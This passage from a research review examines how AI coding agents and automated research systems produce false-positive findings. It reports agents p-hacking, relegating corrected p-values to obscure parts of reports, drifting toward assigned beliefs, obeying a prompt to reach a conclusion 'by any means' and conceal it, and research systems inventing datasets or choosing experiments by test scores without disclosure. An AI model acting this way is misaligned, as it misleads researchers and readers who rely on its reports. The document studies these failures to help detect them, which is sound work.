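The final estimate is the average of all the stored scores. Under this rule, the same models had a false-positive rate of 6.8%, close to the rate for their first analyses.

The arithmetic of a single score shows why the order matters. Before a batch is open, the locked models predict an outcome of μ₁ for a given unit if it is treated and μ₀ if it is not. The unit's actual outcome is Y. With an even chance of treatment, its score is

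μ₁ − μ₀ + 2(Y − μ₁) if it is treated

μ₁ − μ₀ − 2(Y − μ₀) if it is not

Suppose a beer reviewer will post 10 ratings whether treated or not, so the true effect is zero, and the models wrongly predict 12 with treatment and 9 without. The score is 3 − 4 = −1 if the reviewer is treated and 3 − 2 = 1 if not. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average score is zero, which matches the true effect. The average matches the true effect for any predictions and any effect size, provided that nobody chose the predictions after seeing who was treated. An agent that picks its models afterwards can favour those whose errors happen to add up in one direction.

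Once the system has locked the analysis of a batch, only who gets the treatment is left to chance, and the errors from that average out to zero. This holds for every batch, however the agent used the earlier ones, so the overall estimate is provably unbiased under any search strategy. The confidence intervals are valid in large samples. In a larger check with 2,000 fresh random assignments, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.9% to 95.0% of the time, depending on which model had proposed the adjustments, so a general fault in the method is unlikely to explain the 6.8%.

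He and colleagues then took the adjustments that agents had proposed under the rule, applied each one to the full data, and reported the most significant result. False positives rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%. Since the adjustments were the same, the order of events must have kept false positives down under the rule.

The usual way to search safely is to set some data aside for the search. When the researchers set aside three of the ten batches, the confidence intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment. Lock Before Reveal uses every batch in the final estimate, and a fuller version of the agent produced intervals 13% to 17% narrower than with no adjustment.

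The rule covers only the choice of adjustment for one fixed outcome, and its proof requires a randomized experiment with known assignment probabilities. A health survey has no random assignment to make the errors cancel, and an agent that already has the whole file has no next batch to wait for.

### Asking for a finding

False positives are far more common when an agent can also choose what to study. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which ranged from earnings to psychological distress and were measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and encouraged it to explore. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up time,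 the sample and the details of the regression.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of these trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

Testing eighteen independent outcomes would produce at least one false positive in 60% of trials, even without subgroup analyses. The agents also tested many subgroups, and three of the four models reported a median of 312 to 378 tests per trial.

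An AI analyst might behave unusually on simulated data, so the researchers also used real data from three published economics experiments, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment labels in two and invented a treatment in the third. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 such datasets.

The tests worked properly. When the researchers ran the agents' programs on fresh trials with no effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance. The false positives came from choosing which program to report.

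In a less extreme case from finance, *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) examines whether agents can tell if anything in a dataset predicts investment returns. In 80 samples where nothing did, four agents reported a predictor 36%, 16%, 42% and 40% of the time. A standard test corrected for multiple comparisons gave a false positive in 8% of the study's null samples.

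The agents in the employment trials often corrected for the number of tests they had run, but they never returned the corrected p-value as the requested finding. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all of their significant results somewhere in the report, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. Depending on the model, only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant results gave the corrected p-value in the opening, where a hurried reader would see it.

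A correction for multiple tests would be unreliable even if the agent reported it prominently, because the agent counts only the tests it ran. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol data from a well-known study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. It counted 26 specifications, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When they shuffled the treatment and repeated the task 200 times, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. Gelman and Loken described this problem, in which the correct number of tests includes those the analyst would have run on different data.

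An agent's search is at least repeatable, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate the missing correction. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. Then they give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, and record whether it chooses the same analysis. If p is the reported p-value, they estimate

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is p or lower) / (overall chance of choosing it)

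and the corrected p-value is λ × p. An agent that ignores the results when choosing has a λ of 1. In the simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna's median λ was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. A test based on this correction, which also allows for the limited number of reruns, cut its false positives from 98% to 5.1%.

The correction took 640 reruns for each finding. It also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance. The method also works poorly for an agent that rarely repeats its choices. In 19 of the 99 null trials that produced usable code, no rerun chose the original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a correction and treated the result as not significant.

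### Pressure to reach a particular result

None of those prompts asked for misconduct. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested some that came closer to doing so. In 640 sessions, two coding agents reanalysed data from four published political science studies with null or nearly null results. Some prompts were neutral, and others put increasing pressure on the agent to find a significant effect.

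*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that both agents kept their estimates stable even when a request explicitly asked for significant results, and that they refused direct requests as scientific misconduct. The agents complied with some reworded requests, and their estimates were then inflated most in studies whose designs left more choices open.

This is compatible with the high false-positive rates in the employment trials, because Asher and colleagues gave the agents particular studies to reanalyse, whereas a request for "one compelling finding" leaves the question open and sounds like ordinary research. Claude Sonnet 5.5's results varied greatly with the setting. It reported a false positive in 74% of the simulated employment trials. But when Gunsilius and colleagues asked it for the most statistically compelling result in the minimum-wage data, it declined to lead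 with one because choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. Its estimated λ there was almost exactly 1. It sometimes recognized the famous dataset, but disguising the data made hardly any difference.

Pressure can also distort how a model describes results it did not produce. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of four sets of results: a real effect, a spurious effect caused by another variable, a well-supported null result, and a study too small to settle the question. They paired each summary with each of four instructions and collected 30 reports per pairing, 480 in all. A second language model compared each report with the correct interpretation.

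With a neutral instruction, only one report in 120 got the facts wrong. When the model was told to be brutally critical, 97% of its reports on the real effect wrongly cast doubt on it. These errors are partly a result of following instructions, since the model was told to look only for weaknesses. They still matter to anyone who hopes to catch false discoveries by asking for a hostile review, because a reviewer that rejects real effects as readily as false ones provides little information.

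Under an instruction to search for positive signals, every report on the study that was too small misstated what it showed. Most of these reports called the result a clean null rather than claiming an effect, but the study could not rule out an effect. None of the 120 reports on the spurious effect got the facts wrong under any instruction, perhaps because the summary showed that the effect failed a robustness check.

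### Choosing the wrong test

An analyst who runs a single test can still get an invalid p-value if the test does not suit the data. In a cancer genetics example from *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 tested whether tumours with more mutations also have a higher share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values dominated the data. GPT-5.4 identified them but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and it reported a highly significant link. A rank-based test, which extreme values hardly affect, found no significant link.

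To measure such errors, the researchers built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives the agent a question and a dataset but no method, so the agent must choose a test, run it, and report a p-value and a conclusion. The answer key comes from running the original experts' analysis. A task counts as hard if it needs a more specialized method or if the researchers deliberately added faults to the data.

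Each answer gets two scores. The lenient score requires only the right conclusion about significance. The strict score also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.03, a p-value between about 0.008 and 0.05 passes.

| Model | Easy tasks, right conclusion | Easy tasks, p-value also close | Hard tasks, right conclusion | Hard tasks, p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
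| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 58.3% of hard tasks, a poor result given that a coin toss would be right half the time. Nearly half of those correct conclusions came with a p-value far from the reference. Some of those p-values may still be valid, since the researchers accept that several methods can be defensible for one question. The share of tasks with a correct conclusion but a p-value far from the reference is therefore an upper estimate of how often the model reached the right conclusion through an invalid analysis.

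With Fisher-R1, the researchers tried to fix the problem through training, starting from the small Qwen models. They generated 8,642 simulated tasks for which they knew the right method. The model first learned to imitate 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on simulated tasks with automatic rewards. 90% of the reward depended on how close the model's p-value was to the correct one, and 10% on its conclusion, because checking the conclusion mainly tests whether it agrees with the p-value the model reported.

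Training made the 14-billion-parameter version slightly better than GPT-5.4 on hard tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Miao and colleagues examined one run per task before and after training:

| Result on 425 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion and close p-value | 124 | 212 |
| Run failed for operational reasons | 185 | 36 |
| Wrong method | 50 | 29 |

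Most of the improvement came from completing the work. The use of wrong methods fell by less than half, and the trained model still passed only 23% of the tasks with deliberately damaged data.

P-Bench gives the agent one hypothesis at a time, so it cannot detect selective reporting. Better knowledge of methods doesn't prevent selective reporting. GPT-6-Luna reported false positives in 98% of null trials, but when Gunsilius and colleagues had newer models review its analyses of the minimum-wage data, the reviewers rated at least 98.5% of them methodologically sound.

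### When a language model labels the data

In all of these experiments, the AI analyst worked on existing data. But social scientists also use language models to create data, by labelling thousands of texts as, say, left-wing or right-wing, and then run ordinary statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from how someone set up the labelling, including the choice of model and prompt wording. It can happen by accident or on purpose.

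Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets using 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

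| Error, judged against human labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a difference where human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Misses a difference | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Reports a difference in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, and the smallest models were wrong about half the time.

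Random labels produced far fewer false positives than GPT-4o's labels. Random mistakes affect both groups equally, so they hide differences and seldom create them. But a language model's mistakes can follow a pattern. If the model tends to label blunt language as right-wing, and one party writes more bluntly, the labels will show an ideological difference that comes from style. Labelling more texts would make this data artifact look more certain.

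Models that label texts accurately can still produce wrong conclusions. In one task, some models scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure, but their labels led to wrong conclusions for half of the hypotheses.

The 26% rate is not directly comparable with the 5% expected on null data, because Baumann and colleagues count a hypothesis as having no difference when the test on human labels gives a p-value above 0.05. Some of those hypotheses may describe real differences that the human labels were too few to confirm, and a slight change in the labels can push a p-value of 0.06 below the threshold. Disagreements were most common near 0.05, where the false positive rate approached 70%, but they were still substantial at p-values far from the threshold.

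For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, so someone determined to find an effect would rarely fail. A rate about this high is expected from trying 90 combinations, since 90 independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, the rate was still 69.7%. A reader who sees only the chosen combination could not tell that others had been tried, so the researchers recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

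Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels reduced the false positive rate to about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction left it at 30% to 40%. Corrections for the model's errors can restore the intended 5%, but they increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The models in this study are several generations old, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But among the larger models tested, extra size helped only slightly.

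### How far these rates carry over to real research

A false-positive rate is more informative alongside the rate at which the same analyst detects real effects. In a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that an effect is real by 16. With the 11.1% false-positive rate from the study of repeated revision and the same power, it would multiply them by about 7, which is still useful evidence. In the employment trials, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of trials with no effect and in 100% of trials with one. A significant result from GPT-6-Luna therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.02, so it is almost no evidence that the programme worked.

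Real research contains a mixture of these situations, in proportions nobody has measured. Surveys have measured how many researchers use coding agents, but not how many ask for "something interesting", specify the analysis in advance, or run an agent again after a disappointing answer. The experiments leave out such reruns. Gunsilius and colleagues fix the prompt before anyone sees the data, whereas a researcher can keep changing it in response to the results.

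The rates may also soon be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues found that giving agents a political viewpoint swayed the conclusions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 5.5. They cite Queen and Zou, who found that most published findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months. New models could do better or worse than those tested, and the differences between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna are already large.

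Some errors also cannot occur in null data made by assigning a treatment at random, because random assignment breaks any link between the treatment and faults in the data, such as a badly calibrated scanner or a default map location. An agent can therefore pass every one of these tests and still mistake a default location in Kansas for a real concentration of internet users.

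## Experiments in which many AI analysts answer one question from the same data

Most research questions have no known correct answer to check against, but researchers can still give the same question and dataset to many analysts and see how much their answers differ. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues did this with 161 social scientists in 73 teams in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022). Each team used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the analysis choices that the organizers recorded explained very little of the variation.

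Part of the spread arose because the teams answered different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the data contained two measures of immigration and six kinds of support, from jobs to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than find the best possible test.

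The organizers had also asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy before the work began. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used those answers to examine whether beliefs shaped results. The working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reported that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the pattern to a coding error that had in effect left out 80 results from four teams that contradicted the pattern. After they corrected the error, the link between ideology and results was no longer statistically significant.

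### Agents with opposing beliefs

With AI analysts, an experimenter can assign the beliefs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned beliefs about the immigration question and three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. They wrote two opposing beliefs for each question and gave each belief to 20 agents, 160 in all. The prompt for the anti-immigration agents, for example, described them as scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. Every prompt also told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, without requesting a particular result.

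Each agent, a copy of Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked through ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, looked at the results and planned the next ten. At the end it chose one of its 100 specifications as its headline finding.

The agents estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the pro-immigration agents' headline estimates were 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents'. The corresponding gap between human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. Given Auspurg and Brüderl's correction, the human gap in that comparison may not be real. The agents' gap doesn't depend on the human one, because only the assigned belief differed between the two groups of agents. It is also much larger than the median estimate across thousands of specifications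 that passed a review, which was a fall of 0.17 points.

Agents with opposing beliefs also reached different results on the other three questions. On immigration, the gap appeared again when Miao and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code, and when they told every agent to estimate the same quantity.

They then made null data by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their beliefs, by 0.8 points on average, which was less than half the gap on the real data. Analytic choices can therefore produce opposing findings even when there is no real effect.

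The agents differed from the human teams most in how significant their results looked. The average z-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7 between the two camps of agents and by 0.6 between the human teams.

### Which analyses an agent ran, and which it reported

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. In the first round, the two sides' average estimates were nearly identical on all four questions. The averages diverged over the next nine rounds, as the agents saw results and decided what to try next. The gap widened again when the agents chose a headline result, because they tended to pick one closer to their assigned belief than their average result in the tenth round.

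In the logs, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent ran a simple regression and got almost the same result, that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and planned to adjust for them. Both reactions are reasonable, and the second is standard practice, but looking for flaws only when a result is unwelcome creates bias.

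That adjustment tended to make results more negative, so it didn't generally help the pro-immigration side. The measure of immigration mattered more. Specifications based on the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while those based on recent migration flows tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. A model given only a description of each specification could distinguish positive from negative results with an AUC of 0.92, so an analyst who knows the data well could aim for a desired result without trying many alternatives.

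Readers of the final reports would have had trouble noticing any of this. An AI reviewer, running on a different model from the analysts, found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). The gaps described above come from those 137 reports alone. Each report in a sample of 40 also went to three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs.

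These figures don't establish that the analyses were sound. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as in a typical published paper. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of the sample, but reviewers who passed reports at random at similar rates would agree on 60% to 70%. The review does show that a one-sided search is hard to detect from the kind of description that journals print.

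A complete run of 100 specifications took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, or less than two cents per specification.

### Disagreement without assigned beliefs

Agents also disagree when nobody gives them a belief. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models' analyses can vary between runs with identical settings. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents independently tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed.

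Often a single choice produced most of the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be right, since a fund can trade fewer shares at higher prices. For market efficiency, some agents kept the sign of a correlation and others dropped it, and this choice alone changed the median from a fall of 0.6% a year to a rise of 1.6%.

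The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. After reading them, 42% changed a measure, but the estimates stayed about as far apart. In the last stage, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao interpret this as imitation, since the agents had no analytical reason to switch. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

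The experiment cost $1,558, or about $3.50 per agent per stage. The human study it imitated took 343 researchers and roughly 27 years of combined work.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose using agents to measure how unusual a reported result is, since agents can run thousands of analyses cheaply. They call their measure the m-value, for "multiverse", statisticians' term for the set of all reasonable analyses of a question.

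Call the dataset D, an analysis A and the result of that analysis T(D, A), which could be an effect size or a z-statistic. If a researcher reports the result t₀, its m-value is

m = 2 × min{ P[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], P[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

Here P is the probability over analyses drawn from the acceptable ones, with the data held fixed. A p-value is instead a probability over hypothetical new data, with the analysis held fixed. Doubling the smaller probability counts extreme results in both directions, as an ordinary two-sided test does.

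Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so they estimate the m-value with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral prompt.
2. Many agents with each prompt analyse the data and log every specification they fit.
3. An AI reviewer removes specifications with major errors.
4. The m-value is twice the share of the remaining results that are at least as far out as the reported one, on the same side.

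Suppose the agents log 1,000 acceptable analyses, of which 20 have a z-statistic of 3 or more and 200 have one of −3 or less. A researcher who reports z = 3 gets an m-value of 2 × 20/1,000 = 0.04, and a researcher who reports z = −3 gets 2 × 200/1,000 = 0.40. Both results have a p-value of 0.003, but the positive one is much rarer among the analyses that someone could have run.

For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 specifications, and 4,392 passed the review. The central 95% of z-statistics from those that passed ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same data found both strongly significant negative effects and significant positive ones. The central 95% of effect estimates spanned a range nearly three times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis. The 60 runs cost about $100 in total.

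Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 of the human teams. If the human specifications were typical of the agents' set, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. One anti-immigration analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 (a p-value below 10^-30) and an m-value of 0.03.

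They regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams, but there are other possible explanations. The 42 teams contributed about 21 specifications each, so they were not each presenting one chosen result. The humans may also have looked extreme because the agents' analyses were too alike.

### What the m-value depends on

Some evidence supports that second possibility. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never tried. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes from year to year, which 58% of the human teams had done. The wording of the instructions may partly explain the agents' uniformity.

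Miao and colleagues also told their agents which seven kinds of choice to vary. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) warn in *ForkSCOPE* that a list drawn up in advance can miss choices nobody anticipated and so understate the uncertainty. In another experiment, where agents had freer instructions, about a third of the 1,120 recovered choices did not fit the list the researchers used to classify them.

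A result's m-value can depend heavily on which AI model the agents use. Gao and Xiao ran a check with 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. The one that used dollars found a rise of 5.8% a year. Against the Codex agents, that result has an m-value of about 2 × 1/35 = 0.06, assuming no other agent's estimate was as high. Among the 150 Claude agents, it is almost exactly the median, so its m-value is close to 1. The choice of model mattered much less on the immigration question. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with Codex, the m-values of 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05. Miao and colleagues required every agent to vary its measures, which may be why the two reference sets matched so well.

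The m-value also depends on what counts as one question. Engzell's objection applies because the reference set mixes attitudes to pensions with attitudes to jobs, and migration flows with the share of residents born abroad. An analysis can look extreme just because it studies an outcome that most others do not.

A typical result can be wrong even with a perfect reference set. Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible choices behind ten published management studies, rate their validity and run combinations of the valid ones. For one study, 93% of 192 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and in 91 of them the effect was also statistically significant. Only one of those 91 passed a negative control, a test run where no effect can exist, in this case on data from before the outcome. The published effect was typical of the valid analyses, but nearly all of them appear to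 share a fault.

A correct result can also have a small m-value, for example if only one analyst in fifty knows that a scanner reads high and adjusts for it. The m-value can show that a conclusion depends on unusual choices, but someone still has to judge whether those choices were better or worse than the usual ones.

### Asking agents to support a hypothesis

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared mild beliefs with open requests for a particular conclusion. They used three questions:

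- Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? In an earlier study of the same data, 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of bias and nine had not.
- Does AI assistance make programmers slower? The data came from a randomized trial.
- Do Americans who watch more television news have policy positions that match their ideology more closely?

The researchers specified the quantity to estimate for each question, so the agents couldn't disagree by measuring different things. Four language models worked under five prompts. The first prompt was neutral, the second called the hypothesis probably false, and the third told the agent to expect confirmation while following sound practice. The fourth asked the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis. The fifth added that the agent must reach that goal by any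 means and must not mention this in its report.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the fifth prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The difference between the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts was much smaller.

An AI auditor checked all 4,946 runs and rejected a third for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts, 53% under the fourth and 57% under the fifth. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them.

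This auditor had more information than the reviewers in the study of opposing beliefs. It read the whole transcript, including the code and intermediate results, so it could see an agent searching. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models tested. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. Sonnet may have done better work or judged its own work leniently.

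Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written specification of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around that team's answer. Such a detailed specification left the agents little room to disagree, at least for this analysis.

### Estimates and verdicts

A conclusion can also change when the estimates do not. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to the immigration data and separated an agent's choice of methods from its final conclusion about the hypothesis. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under every prompt.

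With a neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 specifications per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of human teams. Most estimates from all three groups were indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code concluded in 2 of its 20 runs that immigration reduces support for social policy, and Codex did so in 3.

Another prompt told the agents that they believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. Both agents changed their methods somewhat, but their average estimates hardly moved. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases that could be due to chance.

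A third prompt instructed the agents to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code now supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

This contrast arises partly because Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification an agent ran. An agent that runs 50 specifications and bases its conclusion on the few that fit will barely change the average estimate. Anyone who checked only the table of estimates would have missed the change in the verdicts.

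They attribute Claude Code's reversal to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for instance that four of six estimates must be significantly negative. Under the third prompt, 8 did. That drop is too small to explain 16 additional supportive verdicts, and at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis. The number of conclusions that quoted the planned rule fell more, from 10 under the neutral prompt to 2 under the third, so writing a rule down gave little protection if the agent did not have to apply it.

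### What moves a conclusion

| Experiment | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of asking for support |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Headline estimates on immigration 2.0 points apart | No such prompt |
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest change in support | Support 34 to 66 points higher than under the sceptical prompt |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No clear change in estimates or verdicts | Claude Code's support rose from 10% to 90%, Codex's from 15% to 25% |

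An explicit request usually had a large effect, but Codex mostly resisted it, and so did Asher and colleagues' agents when a prompt asked them for significant results. Only Miao and colleagues found that a belief alone changed conclusions substantially, and several features of their design could explain the difference.

Their agents had more chances to drift than those of the other two teams, which stated the belief once and did not prescribe a series of rounds. The prompt for each of the ten rounds began by telling the agent to recall its perspective, and the agent could see all the earlier results when it chose its next specifications. It then had to pick one of 100 results. There was almost no gap after one round, so researchers who stopped there would have concluded that beliefs have little effect.

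Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing camps, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared believers with neutral agents, who would probably be closer to believers than committed opponents would be. With 20 runs per prompt, the rise in Claude Code's supportive verdicts from 10% to 25% has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The average estimate can also shift without changing a yes-or-no verdict.

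The model may also matter. The agents that drifted ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Gunsilius and colleagues found was swayed by a political viewpoint, while Sonnet 5.5 was not. But the gap on immigration also appeared with Codex, so it isn't unique to Sonnet 4.6.

None of the three experiments tested whether the reminders alone make a difference. Repeating the immigration experiment without them would take 40 runs and cost about $67, at $1.68 per run.

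## Audits of the papers and reports that AI research systems write

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the question and recorded what the agent did with it. An auditor of an AI research system has to infer what the system did from the finished paper.

A paper can mislead through fabrication, careless reporting or selection. Fabrication means reporting data or results that nobody produced. Careless reporting means wrongly describing work that the system did. Selection means reporting real results but leaving out others that would change what they mean, and p-hacking is one form of it. Auditors don't always use these words the same way. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts any discrepancy between a paper and its code or results as a possible fabrication, which includes much careless reporting.

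### A separate test for each fault

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write them up. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the training data of the systems' language models. Each record is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to build a model that learns the rule from examples.

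A researcher can make a method look good by testing it on easy data. To test for this, Luo and colleagues gave each AI research system a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with random names to hide the order, and asked it to choose four. When AI Scientist v2 was given the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the figure was 18%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of its selections, it took the first four datasets on the list, however the list was ordered.

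To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only 80% or 70%. A score clearly above that limit would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. Neither system trained on them in any of its 20 runs, but six of the 40 runs still beat the limit, and four of those scored between 97% and 100%. In these runs the system had used only part of the data supplied or had generated a new dataset, and some of the resulting papers did not mention this.

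News coverage described this more harshly. Library Learning Space's *AI agents may be skilled researchers* (2026) reprints the opening of a May 2026 *Science* story, and a longer excerpt on the same site lists "making up data" among the systems' offences. Kasirzadeh told the funder Schmidt Sciences that the systems invent data simply to make performance look stronger. The evidence on why they do this is mixed. In one Agent Laboratory run with an invented dataset, the reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping, and the model scored 66%, below the 70% limit. Whatever the reason, a reader of the paper would wrongly believe that the system had used the benchmark. According to the summary of Kasirzadeh's talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), the systems also peek at test data, but the audit did not find this.

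Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems misuse metrics by reporting only the most flattering one. They invented two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then mislabelled test records in a way that lowered one measure more than the other. Neither system showed a pattern of reporting only the better result. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure whenever the prompt listed it first, including in ten runs where that measure came out worse. AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss.

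The clearest fault was choosing experiments after seeing their results. Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to pick the one to develop or report. The researchers gave this selector sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training data, the validation data (which are meant for choosing between models) and the test data. They then reversed only the order of the test scores. A selector that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

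The share of the time that Agent Laboratory picked the top experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and for AI Scientist v2 it fell from 82% to 31.5%. AI Scientist v2 had never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, but it did so 49% of the time once that experiment had the best test score.

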